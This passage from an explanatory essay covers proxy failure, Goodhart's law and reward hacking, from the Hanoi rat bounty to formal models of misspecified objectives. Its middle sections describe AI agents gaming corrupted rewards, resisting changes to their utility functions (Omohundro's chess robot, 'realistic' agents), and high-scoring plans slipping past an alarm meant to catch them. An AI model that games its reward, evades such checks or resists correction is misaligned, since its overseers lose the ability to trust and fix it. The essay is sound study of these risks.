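# Proxy failure and the case for questioning a system's objective from outside

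## Proxies, purposes and how they come apart

Proxy failure occurs when trying to raise a measure causes it to diverge from what people chose it to track. Most of what people want is hard to measure directly, so they measure something related and try to improve that. Schools raise test scores because they want educated pupils, and governments raise GDP because they want people to live well. The measured quantity is the *proxy*, and what people want is the *purpose*. Often both improve for a while, and then the proxy keeps improving while progress toward the purpose stalls or reverses. Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law, and AI researchers call one form of it *reward hacking*, in which a trained system earns a high score in a way its designers did not want.

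Few people dispute that proxies can fail. The disagreement is over whether a system that works to raise a proxy could notice the failure on its own, or whether the objective needs questioning from outside. Following that debate requires a fairly exact idea of how a proxy diverges from its purpose, and a rat hunt in colonial Vietnam illustrates most of what that involves.

### The Hanoi rat bounty

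In 1902 the French authorities in Hanoi feared an outbreak of bubonic plague. Researchers had recently identified rat fleas as the carrier, and brown rats had moved into the new sewers under the French quarter. The city's sewer workers refused to hunt them and went on strike, so officials offered the public a few cents for every rat. The historian Michael Vann found the daily tallies in a French archive in 1995. He told Franceschini in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt* that the first sheets list a few hundred kills a day, later ones commonly list 7,000 to 14,000, and the highest count is over 20,000.

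Hunters had to hand in only the tail because the officials did not want thousands of carcasses at city hall, Vann explains in *Interview with Michael G. Vann* (Gilbert, 2018). After about three months, the officials learned that live, tailless rats were running around just outside the city. Villagers in the suburbs had set up rat farms, and smugglers were bringing rats to Hanoi from all over northern Vietnam. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) adds that when the city cancelled the bounty, people released their now worthless rats and the population surged.

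The count rose by the same amount whether a tail came from a farm or a sewer. When Vann first opened the file, he found about a hundred sheets of figures and could not tell what they meant. It took him years of work in other archives to find out.

John and colleagues use the case to introduce four terms, which they then apply to schools, firms, brains and animals. The *regulator* is the part of a system that pursues a goal by giving feedback, here the colonial government. The *goal*, their word for the purpose, is the state the regulator is trying to bring about, here a city with fewer rats. The *agents* are whatever the feedback acts on, here the people who brought in tails. The *proxy* is the output of the agents that the regulator uses as a stand-in for the goal, here the tails. None of these roles requires a mind. A market can be a regulator, and so can a population of peahens whose choice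 of mates favours peacocks with large tails.

Hanoi needed a proxy because a continuous census of its rats was not feasible, and even with a perfect census, the city would not have known whom to pay. John and colleagues think nearly every regulator faces a similar problem. Many goals cannot be observed directly, and nobody can foresee every consequence of what the agents might do. A regulator that wants to choose consistently between options also has to rank them, which in practice pushes it towards a single number.

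According to John and colleagues, a proxy starts to fail when two conditions hold together: feedback based on the proxy matters to the agents, and the agents can raise the proxy without advancing the goal. The bounty met the first condition, and rat farming met the second because it raised the count without clearing the sewers. How soon anyone finds such a method depends on the *optimisation pressure*, which is how hard, and over how wide a range of options, a system searches for a higher proxy score. In their account, Hanoi increased the pressure when it opened the scheme to the general population, because many more people then looked for ways to get tails cheaply.

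The rat farmers knew what they were doing, but proxy failure does not require intent. John and colleagues also describe addiction as a proxy failure. Dopamine signals serve the brain as a proxy for the value of an action, and many addictive drugs raise the signal without supplying the value. The brain then strengthens the patterns that led to the drug, though no part of it is trying to cheat. John and colleagues caution that pressure towards failure does not always lead to failure, and they list things that hold it in check. They use "failure" as in "market failure", to mean a divergence that may be partial. For example, school grades can inflate for years and still rank the pupils correctly.

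### Where the idea comes from

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that when people try to use a statistical pattern to control something, the pattern "will tend to collapse". This is narrower than the claim now known as Goodhart's law, since it concerns relationships between economic quantities that a government hopes to exploit. The social scientist Donald Campbell made a related claim about social statistics, that the more weight an indicator carries in decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the processes it is meant to monitor. Manheim and Garrabrant quote both in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) and think Campbell's arguably came first.

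The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is usually traced to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing in 1997 about the auditing of British universities. Her version is the easiest of the three to remember and the least exact. It doesn't explain why the measure gets worse, and it makes failure sound total and certain, which the grade example contradicts.

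### Four mechanisms

None of the original authors defined Goodhart's law formally, so the name now covers several different processes. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four.

*Regressional* failure comes from noise. Suppose a firm hires whoever scores highest on an entrance test, and the score is ability plus luck. The top scorer is probably able and was probably lucky too, so her ability will tend to be less far above average than her score. If ability and luck are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally, then a candidate who scores 30 points above the mean is, on average, only 15 points above it in ability. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the effects because it occurs with every inexact measure. Taken alone, it is fairly mild, since the firm still does better by hiring high scorers than by hiring at random.

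A wind gauge illustrates the *extremal* kind. It may work well up to its design speed and read too low beyond that. Damage estimates based on its readings will then be roughly right on ordinary days and badly wrong in a hurricane. The relationship between proxy and purpose held over the range in which people had checked it, but searching for extreme values of the proxy leads outside that range.

In *causal* failure, the regulator's own action breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. Wind speed in a valley is a good guide to how much power a windmill there would produce, until a planner acts on it by filling the valley with windmills, which slow the wind. This can happen even if the planner understood the original relationship correctly.

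The Hanoi rat bounty, which archival records document, is a case of *adversarial* failure, in which agents with their own aims exploit the regulator's choice of measure. The usual example is a bounty on cobras in British India that led people to breed them, but Manheim and Garrabrant treat that story as only supposedly historical.

The mechanisms often occur together, and only the adversarial one needs a second party. They also differ in how well past data can predict them. A firm that knows how noisy its test is can discount the scores in advance. But readings taken on calm days, however many, do not show where a gauge stops working, and a record of honestly caught rats would not have predicted the rat farms.

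### A model of what the proxy leaves out

Manheim and Garrabrant sort failures by cause, but they do not say how bad the failures get or whether the purpose must suffer at all. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a small mathematical model to answer those questions. The model was meant for AI systems, but it fits a university department or a health service about as well.

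In this model, the state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each feature that a person cares about. More of any feature is better, but resources are limited. A cost function rises with every feature, and only states whose cost is at or below zero are possible. Each feature also has a minimum value. The person cannot write down everything she cares about, so she gives the machine a proxy that depends on only J of the features, where J is smaller than L. The machine then moves the world from one possible state to another, raising the proxy as high as it can. The model assumes almost nothing about the route it takes.

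Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that ranks posts for a website's users. The designers' true utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so they put revenue and engagement quality into the proxy. Users' limited attention is the cost constraint. When the researchers run the example, true utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly while the proxy keeps rising. The same eventually happens whichever two features they put into the proxy.

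Their first theorem partly explains this. If the process settles at some state, every feature that the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value there.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the process had settled at a state where some omitted feature was still above its floor. Lowering that feature a little would leave the proxy unchanged, because the proxy does not depend on it, and would reduce the cost, because cost rises and falls with every feature. The machine could then use the freed budget to increase a feature that the proxy does count, which would raise the proxy. So the state was not the best one for the proxy, and the process would not have settled there.

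In this argument, the omitted features are simply a source of spare resources, and nobody needs to bear them malice or even dislike them. The argument also does not show that the outcome is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the result "may not even be suboptimal", and they are right, because if the omitted features matter little, the gains in the other features may justify depleting them.

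The theorem covers more than incomplete lists, because it requires the proxy to increase with the features it counts but does not require the same of the purpose. Suppose people care only about x and track y because the two have been correlated in the past. If x and y draw on the same budget, a machine that maximises y will reduce x to its minimum, and the correlation will disappear.

A proxy can also be defective because it rewards something it shouldn't. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies a proxy that gives a large reward for the real goal and, by a slight error, a small one for an intermediate step. Reaching the real goal commits the agent to a long time in a state that earns little, so a policy that maximises the average reward stays at the intermediate step.

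The Hanoi case fits the model only partly. In the model, the omitted features get worse because the machine diverts resources from them. John and colleagues note that breeding rats diverted effort from the goal and also harmed it directly.

### An example with numbers

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2026) works through a numerical example of the model. Two features matter, x and y, say happiness and beauty, and the purpose is their sum, x + y. Neither can fall below 0, and the budget is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, so each further unit of a feature uses twice as much of the budget as the unit before. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone.

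| Point (x, y) | Proxy: x | Purpose: x + y | Origin of the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 3 | 6 | the paper's example |
| (3.32, 3.32) | 3.32 | 6.64 | the paper's example |
| (4, 2) | 4 | 6 | arithmetic |
| (4.2, 0.70) | 4.2 | 4.90 | arithmetic |
| (4.25, 0) | 4.25 | 4.25 | the paper's example |

The proxy rises at every step. The purpose rises once and then falls, ending well below where it began. At (3, 3) the world has used 16 of its 20 units of budget, so there is room to improve x without reducing y. At (3.32, 3.32) the budget is used up and the purpose is at its maximum. From there, every gain in x reduces y, and the reduction per unit of x keeps growing. Near the balanced point, a small gain in x reduces y by about the same amount. At (4, 2) the reduction is four times the gain, at (4.2, 0.70) more than eleven times, and at the corner nineteen times. (These rates are arithmetic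 too.) None of this shows up in x. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain that, in general, trade-offs that are worthwhile at first turn bad because each further unit of a feature is worth less or requires giving up more of something else. In this example, only the second reason applies.

The table shows one of many possible paths. The model determines only where the process ends, so a machine that maximises x could reach the corner along a path on which the purpose never rises.

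Suppose the same process starts at (2, 2), where the purpose is 4. The machine maximises x, runs y down to 0 and arrives at the same corner, where the purpose is 4.25. Someone who compared the end with the beginning would see a slight improvement and have no complaint, although 6.64 was available.

Neth calls the gap between the best possible state and the one the proxy leads to *ideal proxy loss*. Here it is about 2.4 wherever the process starts. *Actual proxy loss* is the gap between the starting point and the end, which is 1.75 from (3, 3) and minus 0.25, a small gain, from (2, 2). Whether a proxy has "failed" can depend on which loss a person means.

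### When does the purpose suffer?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem is meant to identify when optimisation must end badly. It relies on a condition that Neth calls *Compactness*. For any level of the purpose, however low, the set of states that satisfy the cost constraint (ignoring the floors) and reach at least that level must be closed and bounded. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction eventually leads to states that either violate the cost constraint or fall below the chosen level.

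If Compactness holds, the theorem guarantees that optimising any proxy that omits a feature will eventually drive the purpose to or below any given level, however low, provided the floor is set low enough. If Compactness does not hold, this guarantee fails for at least one proxy.

Neth thinks the condition is too weak, because the guarantee depends on how low the floors are. His example satisfies Compactness, but optimisation from (2, 2) does no harm because the floor at y = 0 stops the decline in time. If the floor were at −1, the process would end near (4.29, −1) with a purpose value of about 3.29, which is worse than the initial 4 (again by arithmetic). Compactness therefore guarantees harm only if the omitted features can fall far enough, and it does not ensure that they can.

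Neth also thinks Compactness is too strong, because it rules out every purpose that has a worst possible value. For such a purpose, one can choose a level so low that every state reaches it. The set in the definition is then the whole feasible region, which has no lower bound, so Compactness fails. But proxies surely also fail in worlds where there is a limit to how bad things can be. Neth takes the same example and passes x + y through an S-shaped function, so that the purpose always lies between 0 and 1. This leaves the ranking of states unchanged, so the best state is still (3.32, 3.32), and the proxy still leads to the corner. Compactness held before the change but not after it, so it depends on the scale used to measure the purpose as well as on how the purpose ranks states.

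In fairness, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell set out to show that the harm can be arbitrarily large, which is impossible by definition if the purpose has a worst value. Neth asks only whether people end up worse off, and offers two other conditions.

*Minimal Balance* is the condition that in any state where the purpose is at its maximum, at least one omitted feature is above its floor. Together with the first theorem, this means that the proxy never leads to the best state, because it leads to a state where all the omitted features are at their floors. Neth defends the condition by comparing the features to parties bargaining over a fixed stock of resources, where a good settlement would not leave every unrepresented party with nothing. In the numerical example, Minimal Balance holds whether the process starts at (3, 3) or at (2, 2), so it does not distinguish the harmful case from the harmless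 one.

*Actual Balance* requires that some omitted feature starts above its floor, and that every possible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the start. Together with the first theorem, this implies that optimising the proxy eventually makes things worse than leaving them alone. In the example, the best possible state with y at 0 is worth 4.25, so Actual Balance holds for a start at (3, 3), which is worth 6, but fails for a start at (2, 2), which is worth 4. The S-shaped squeeze does not change whether either condition holds, because Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best and Actual Balance only on which states are better than others.

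Neth gives a non-mathematical example of a department that maximises its publication count. The department might gain by letting the significance of each paper fall slightly. But if significance falls as low as it can go, no number of papers will make up for it, and the department would have done better to carry on as before.

The step from Actual Balance to harm is so short that a critic could say the condition nearly assumes its conclusion. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether the condition is true in a given case. Neth finds it plausible because the world is already at least somewhat well-rounded. That seems right for a working department or a tolerable city, but it is less obvious for a place already in a desperate state, as at (2, 2). The condition is also hard to check directly for the people who most need to, because they resorted to a proxy when they could not measure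 the purpose. They would have to know how good the world would be in states nobody has visited, judged by a purpose they could not write down.

The results have other limits, most of which Neth points out. They cover where optimisation ends, but not how soon problems begin. The model has no strategic opponents, and in it the optimiser causes every change in the world. In practice, a purpose can become less well served for unrelated reasons while the proxy is doing some good.

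### What "outside" can mean

If we cannot see the failure from the measure itself, we naturally look for help from outside. "Outside" can mean at least three different things.

The outside view can come from another person or institution. In an extension of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a human looks at the state of the world at regular intervals and then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the machine off. This helps because the human looks at the world. A second office in Hanoi, even with entirely different staff, could have recounted the rat tails every evening and confirmed the tally without learning whether there were fewer rats.

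"Outside" can also mean a second measurement, even one taken by the same people. The officials who paid the bounty could also have counted live rats in a few stretches of sewer. The tailless rats in the suburbs served as an unplanned measurement of this kind. However, Neth observes that a whole set of proxies can miss the same feature. A second measure also comes under the same pressure as the first once it carries rewards, which is roughly Strathern's complaint about audits.

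Finally, it can mean another standard that the same system already holds. The colonial officials paid for rat tails but still wanted fewer rats, so when they heard of a rat farm, they could see what was wrong without an outsider's help. John and colleagues describe something similar within a single person, whose conscious judgement restrains a habit that the dopamine signal keeps rewarding. One remedy Neth considers also depends on such a standard, a rough sense of whether things are getting better or worse.

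These meanings affect what a critic of proxies is claiming. The model gives good support for the modest claim that a system needs a standard other than its proxy. But nothing in the model implies the much larger claim that this standard has to belong to somebody else.

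## The case that a system cannot find the fault in its own objective

Some people hold that the missing standard has to come from somebody else because a system cannot discover that its own objective is wrong. They give three arguments for this, often without distinguishing them. The information argument is that the scores a system receives are consistent with many different purposes. The motive argument is that a system uses its current objective to decide whether to check that objective, and by that standard the check looks like a waste. The selection argument is that a system searching widely for high scores will find the cases in which its own warning signal fails. These arguments rest on different assumptions, so a system could escape one and still be subject to the others.

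### The same scores fit many purposes

In reinforcement learning, a program called the *agent* tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and learns to collect more of it. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies what happens when that number is wrong.

In their model, the world is always in one of a finite number of states, and the agent's actions move it from one to another. Every state has a *true reward* between 0 and 1, which represents what the designers want. The agent sees an *observed reward* instead, which a *corruption function* computes from the state and its true reward. Where the measurement works, the function returns the true reward unchanged.

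One of their examples is a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The corruption function therefore returns 1 in the shower, whatever the true reward is. In a less fanciful case, Amodei and Clark trained an agent on a boat-racing game. It learned to score highly by circling in a small lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, and it lost every race. Corruption of this kind is harder to deal with than ordinary noise because it does not average out in the long run.

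The model measures failure by *regret*, which is how much true reward an agent misses compared with an agent that knew from the start which world it was in. A policy's worst-case regret is its regret in whichever possible world suits it least. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues first suppose that the agent knows nothing about the corruption, so that every true reward function and every corruption function is possible. Their No Free Lunch theorem then holds for any policy π:

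worst-case regret of π ≥ ½ × worst-case regret of the worst policy

In other words, the cleverest agent can at best halve the worst-case regret of the most foolish one.

The proof pairs every world with a mirror image. Suppose the robot can either stand in the shower, where the reading is 1, or bake cakes, where the reading is 0.8. (The numbers here are only for illustration.)

| | Shower | Cakes |
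|---|---|---|
| Observed reward in both worlds | 1 | 0.8 |
| True reward in the first world | 0 | 0.8 |
| True reward in the mirror image | 1 | 0.2 |

In the first world, the shower reading is false and the cake reading is accurate, while in the mirror image the cake reading is false. The construction turns each true reward r into 1 − r and adjusts the corruption function so that the readings stay the same. The robot therefore behaves identically in both worlds, and its true rewards in the two add up to 1 per step whatever it does. If it always bakes, it loses 0.8 per step in the mirror image, and if it always showers, it loses 0.8 per step in the first world. If it divides its time equally, it loses half as much, 0.4 per step, in either world. More experience doesn't help, because the robot would still get the same readings in both worlds.

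Reward learning, in which a system infers what people want from their feedback, has a similar difficulty. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use the term *feasible set* for all the reward functions that fit the feedback equally well, and point out that a system may settle on a wrong one and fail at its task. A system can even do worse by not taking the feedback at face value. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) gives an example with three actions, a, b and c, in which c is the best and the human evaluator cannot tell a from b. A reward function that rates a far above both b and c still fits the feedback. A system that adopted it would choose a, whereas one that maximised the reward as the evaluator perceived it would choose c.

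Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues do not find their theorem surprising. If the reward can be corrupted in any way at all, the observed reward has effectively no connection with the true one, and no agent could learn anything from it. So they turned to a much easier version of the problem, in which the designers guarantee that certain states are free of corruption, and at most a few of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt. The agent can get from any state to any other and can stay wherever it likes. High true reward is also plentiful, since at least half of the risky states are worth at least 1/2.

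They then considered two agents that use Bayes' rule, starting with a probability for each possible world and updating these as readings come in. One maximises the observed reward it expects. The other treats the observed reward only as evidence and maximises the *true* reward it expects, so it would avoid the shower if it thought the reading there was false. As long as two or more states may be corrupt, there are sets of possible worlds in which both agents have an average regret per step that approaches 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of risky states. With 100 risky states, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1.

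The more careful agent fails because different worlds can produce the same readings. Suppose it has visited every state and settled on a favourite. Another possible world has exactly the same readings, but there the favourite has the lowest true reward and the state with the lowest reading is really the best. Only two states need to be corrupt for this to happen. Since the readings are the same, the agent goes to its favourite in that world too and stays there for good.

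This worst-case result shows that these agents can fail given certain sets of possible worlds, but not that an agent will usually be in a world where it fails. An agent can also reduce harm without finding the fault. Under the same assumptions, one that chooses at random among the high-scoring states does far better in the worst case, though it never learns which of them are corrupt.

The theorem applies to outsiders as well as insiders, because the proof does not depend on who is judging. A human inspector who received only the robot's readings could not tell the two worlds apart either. Different data would help both her and the robot, for instance reports about the shower received in the kitchen (an arrangement that Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues call decoupled feedback). Even then, someone has to assume that the reports are not all wrong in a consistent way.

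### What a check is worth to the system

Suppose the missing information is available after all, at a small price. A system's proxy score is 100, and it can run a check on its objective that costs 1 point. With probability 0.7, the check finds nothing. With probability 0.3, it leads to a new target, and once the system pursues that target, its score by the old one falls to 60. If the system evaluates the check by its present objective, it expects

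0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 60 − 1 = 87

as against 100 if it leaves things alone. So it doesn't run the check.

The same decision looks different by the purpose. Suppose that whenever the check leads to a new target, the purpose stood at 20 beforehand and the correction raises it to 50. Counting the cost as 1 here too, the expected gain is

0.3 × (50 − 20) − 1 = 8

and the check was well worth running.

Even if the check used no points, it would still lower the expected proxy score by 12. Letting the system ignore the result would not help, because it would never act on a finding that lowers its score. It would lose 1 point on the check and end up with 99. The system also has more reason to avoid the check as its objective becomes more likely to be wrong. If the probability of a new target is 0.6 instead of 0.3, the check is worth only 75 by the proxy, while the gain by the purpose rises to 17.

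Steve Omohundro made a more general argument of this kind about AI in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), where he argued that self-improvement would lead almost all systems to protect their utility functions from modification. A *utility function* is a numerical ranking of outcomes that defines what a system is trying to achieve. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) describes a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books. Its future self would then work against everything it now pursues, so the change is a disaster by its present goal. *rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes a chess robot whose owner wants to add checkers to its utility function. The robot resists because it would play less chess, even though the owner's request is reasonable.

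Omohundro also mentions exceptions. A system might delete part of its utility function to save storage space. It might adopt a taste for revenge, even when revenge would leave it worse off, and make this known to deter others from harming it. According to *rational agents have universal drives*, a system that had become very poor might accept payment for promoting a marketer's products. In each case, the system changes its objective because the change serves its present objective, not because it has found that objective to be mistaken.

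He even expects such systems to study their goals closely and state them as clearly as possible, so that later versions keep pursuing the same goals. A system can therefore examine its objective in great detail without questioning it.

The argument depends on how a system evaluates its own future. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) makes this precise by comparing three kinds of agent, each able to rewrite itself at any time. It illustrates the difference with a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns the maximum value.

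A *hedonistic* agent judges each future moment by whichever utility function it will have by then, so it replaces its current function with one that counts every situation as perfect. An *ignorant* agent does not consider how changing itself will affect its later actions. It is indifferent to the replacement and may make it by accident. A *realistic* agent predicts the effects of the change and judges them by its current utility function. It keeps that function, because an agent satisfied with any outcome would win fewer games. Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later version it creates of itself will also act optimally by the original utility function.

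They present this as a safety result, and it is one if the utility function is good. But they add that if the designers specified the function incorrectly and want to change it, the agent will resist. The worked example has the same structure, because the figure of 60 comes from using the old target to score a future in which the system pursues the new one. A hedonistic agent would not resist in the same way, but this is no remedy, because it would accept whichever target was easiest to satisfy, and that target might be no closer to the purpose.

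*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists three assumptions behind the proof. The agent must plan with a model of the world and judge future scenarios by its current utility function. It must be able to predict how changing itself would affect its later behaviour, and its utility function must not favour such changes. Model-free agents, which learn what actions bring reward without modelling their consequences, violate the first assumption, and a learned reward function may well violate the last.

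An agent's incentive to preserve its objective can also be ineffective. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) reports simulations in which an agent fails to preserve its reward function despite having an incentive to do so. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) concludes that if an agent optimises imperfectly, its alignment can deteriorate exponentially as it modifies itself, though limited knowledge alone does not have this effect. *AI prediction case study 5* uses humans as a counterexample to the idea that intelligent systems generally behave this way, since humans do not maximise expected utility and often make no effort to become more rational.

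These objections seriously weaken the claim that all capable systems will guard their objectives, but they are less reassuring about faulty objectives. If a system's goal changes because the system plans badly, there is no particular reason to think the change would bring it closer to what people wanted.

### Why a built-in alarm can fail

Designers might avoid the problem of motive by making the check automatic. They could add a signal that estimates how far the proxy has strayed from the purpose, and have the system reject any plan that triggers it. The selection argument explains why this may fail even if the signal is quite accurate.

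The argument begins with the *optimizer's curse*, which is the regressional failure in the entrance test, where the top scorer had probably been lucky. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on a website about AI alignment, describes ten possible actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. The other five would each lose $20, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. None of the estimates is biased, but the action with the highest estimate will be one of the bad five about nine times in ten (calculated from those figures), because errors that large usually make at least one of them look better than all the good ones.

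A system also overestimates the best-looking option by more when it has more options. Suppose every action is worth $10 and the estimates have a standard deviation of $2. The best-looking of ten actions will seem about $3 better than it is, the best-looking of a thousand about $6.50 better, and the best-looking of a million almost $10 better. The error does no harm here because the actions are all equally good, but it does harm when the options a system misjudges most are also bad ones, as with the original ten.

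The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named the combination of this effect and Goodhart's law *Goodhart's Curse*. A powerful system that searches for high values of a proxy tends to choose options for which the proxy overstates how well they serve the purpose, because unusually high values occur there. A more capable system considers more options, so it finds smaller flaws in the proxy.

An alarm that the system has to satisfy becomes part of what the system is searching against. Suppose 1,000 plans score higher than the best honest plan, that all of these are bad, and that the alarm catches 99 bad plans out of every 100. About ten bad plans get past it. A system that takes the highest-scoring plan which doesn't set off the alarm will take one of those ten. Someone who tested the alarm on a random sample of bad plans would call it 99 per cent reliable, yet it almost never prevents the system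 from adopting a bad one. If the search were narrower and turned up only 20 such plans, the chance that at least one got through would be about 18 per cent. (These figures are invented, and they assume that the misses are random and independent.)

The alarm Yudkowsky has in mind is the system's own uncertainty, and the Arbital article explains why it may fail. The article distinguishes V, what people truly value, from T, the formal target they gave the AI, and U, the AI's current estimate of T. The hope is that wherever U is far from V, the AI will also be unsure about T and will act cautiously. But a wide search will tend to select cases in which the AI underestimates its uncertainty, as well as cases in which it knows T very well and T itself is wrong. Learning more about the world brings U closer to T but does not narrow the gap between T and V.

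In the article's example, people define human values to the AI by reference to human brains, and the definition contains a mistake. At first the AI knows little about brains, so it treats what people say and do as evidence about T, and heeds warnings. Later it scans a brain and works out exactly what T requires, which is giving everyone heroin. When people shout at it to stop, it learns nothing new about T. The definition was wrong from the start, but people were protected from the mistake as long as the AI didn't know what T required.

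Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, reach a similar conclusion about prior probabilities, the beliefs a system starts with before it sees any evidence. In principle, a good enough prior would allow a system to foresee that some high-scoring proposals are traps. But they doubt that anyone could rely on this when the system has optimised its proposals to look good according to that same prior. A long record without alarms or failures is also poor evidence about what will happen when the system searches more widely.

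Later work supports the general pattern. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how a high proxy reward goes with genuine quality early in training, until the model moves into unfamiliar territory where the score depends mostly on superficial features of good answers. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can identify in advance the point at which a proxy will fail, because it depends on how often the proxy makes extremely large errors, which people cannot observe beforehand. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, in its own model, that a sufficiently capable agent causes catastrophe by maximising a proxy unless the designers specify that proxy in astronomical detail. In the same model, an agent of limited capability can still do some good with a cruder proxy.

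However, the selection argument describes a tendency, and according to the Arbital article, nobody has yet convincingly written down the exact conditions for Goodhart's Curse. The article credits Garrabrant with a counterexample much like the entrance test, in which proxy and purpose are positively correlated and follow a joint normal distribution. In that case, choosing the option with the highest proxy is the best available strategy.

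Part of the answer may be that good outcomes can score highly by a proxy while something worthless scores far higher. The Arbital article considers an AI that maximises smiles as a proxy for happiness. Making people happy would produce more smiles than usual, but far fewer than filling the world with microscopic smiling faces, which contain no happiness. Whether such a worthless, higher-scoring outcome exists varies from case to case.

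### How far the conclusion holds

A system cannot detect a fault in its objective on its own if two worlds would give it exactly the same observations, the objective is sound in one and faulty in the other, and its assumptions rule out neither. No calculation on those observations can show which world it is in. This follows almost by definition. The No Free Lunch theorem applies because the agent assumes nothing about how its objective might be corrupted, and few real systems are in that position.

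If a system has an accurate model of how its proxy goes wrong, it can sometimes undo most of the error using the proxy alone. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, the purpose follows a normal distribution with variance 1, and the proxy equals the purpose plus or minus 10, with even odds. Taken at face value, the proxy is nearly useless, because the highest readings mostly reflect the added 10. But suppose one option has a proxy reading of 10.4 and another has −8.5. The purpose is almost certainly 0.4 for the first and 1.5 for the second, because the alternatives, 20.4 and −18.5, are extremely improbable. A system that accounts for the error will therefore correctly prefer the second option, despite its much lower reading.

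Vaguer knowledge may not help. The careful Bayesian agent could be sure that very few states were corrupt and still fail, because it didn't know which ones they were. The information argument depends on how specific a system's knowledge is, and no theorem can settle that for systems in general. Anyone who knows what a race is can see what has gone wrong when the boat circles in the lagoon. We need experiments to find out whether language models have comparable knowledge of what their designers intended.

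The motive argument cannot fill this gap, because it rests on the assumption that the fault can be found. In the worked example, the check succeeds 30 per cent of the time, and the system rejects it because it might succeed. Omohundro's chess robot may know that its owner wants it to play checkers. The argument does show that a system which judges everything by its present proxy has no reason to look for a fault, or to correct one it already knows about. For someone who has to live with the system, this may be just as bad as an inability to find the fault, but the remedy is different, because more information would not change the system's behaviour.

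The selection argument gives a reason to distrust any alarm that the system's search can work around, whoever operates it, but it too does not show that a fault is undetectable from inside. Demski and Garrabrant expect human judgement to be unreliable as well when a system has optimised its proposals to please the person judging them. So the selection argument can still apply to an outside inspector whose own sources of information exempt her from the information argument.

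The motive argument itself rests on the questionable assumption that the system treats the proxy as the final measure of what matters. The fall from 100 to 60 is a loss only by the old target. If the system treated its score as fallible evidence about another goal, learning that the target was wrong would be useful to it, and the same check could be worth running.

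## The case for building doubt about the objective into the system

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell and their colleagues at Berkeley want designers to build systems that aim at a person's purpose without knowing for certain what it is, and that treat any objective she writes down as evidence about it. In the earlier example, running a check lowered the system's score by 13 points on its old target but was worth 8 points when measured by the purpose. A system that judged the check by its best estimate of the purpose would choose to run it.

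### Learning the purpose from a person

A robot could try to work out what a person wants by watching her, but it shouldn't adopt her wants as its own. If it watches her make coffee every morning, it should learn to bring her coffee without coming to want coffee itself. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) avoids this mistake by describing the situation as a game between a human and a robot. The human knows the reward function, which depends on a number θ. The robot knows only which values θ might have and how probable each one is. In every round, both players see the state of the world, choose an action and observe what the other did. Both receive the same reward, based on the true θ, so the robot does well only if the human does.

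In the example, the human and the robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She goes first and can make two items. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she makes two staples whenever θ is below 1/3. If the robot started out treating all values of θ as equally likely, and it sees her make two staples, it concludes that θ is between 0 and 1/3. It will get no more information, so its best policy is to act as though θ were 1/6, the average of those values, and make 90 staples.

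The shared reward also gives the human a reason to teach. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1. Working alone, she would make the staples. But a robot that sees two staples will make 90 more, worth 45.9, while one that sees a staple and a paperclip will make 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 in the first round to gain 4.1 in the second. (The totals are arithmetic from the paper's figures.)

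Such games take a lot of computation to solve. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced this computation exponentially and relaxed the assumption that the human acts rationally.

### Reading a reward function as evidence

Most designers write a reward function rather than demonstrate what they want. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that the robot should treat the reward function, like a demonstration, as evidence of what the designer wants. They assume that a designer tends to choose a reward function that produces good behaviour *in the environment she had in mind*. The robot therefore infers which true purposes would have made her choice sensible there.

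"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a robot that has to reach a target. Its designer expects dirt and grass, so she rewards it for arriving quickly and keeping off the grass. The robot then encounters lava, which she never considered. Because there was no lava in training, the robot would have behaved the same there whatever value her reward function gave to lava. If the robot knows where she tested it, it can work this out and conclude that her reward function is no guide to how it should treat lava.

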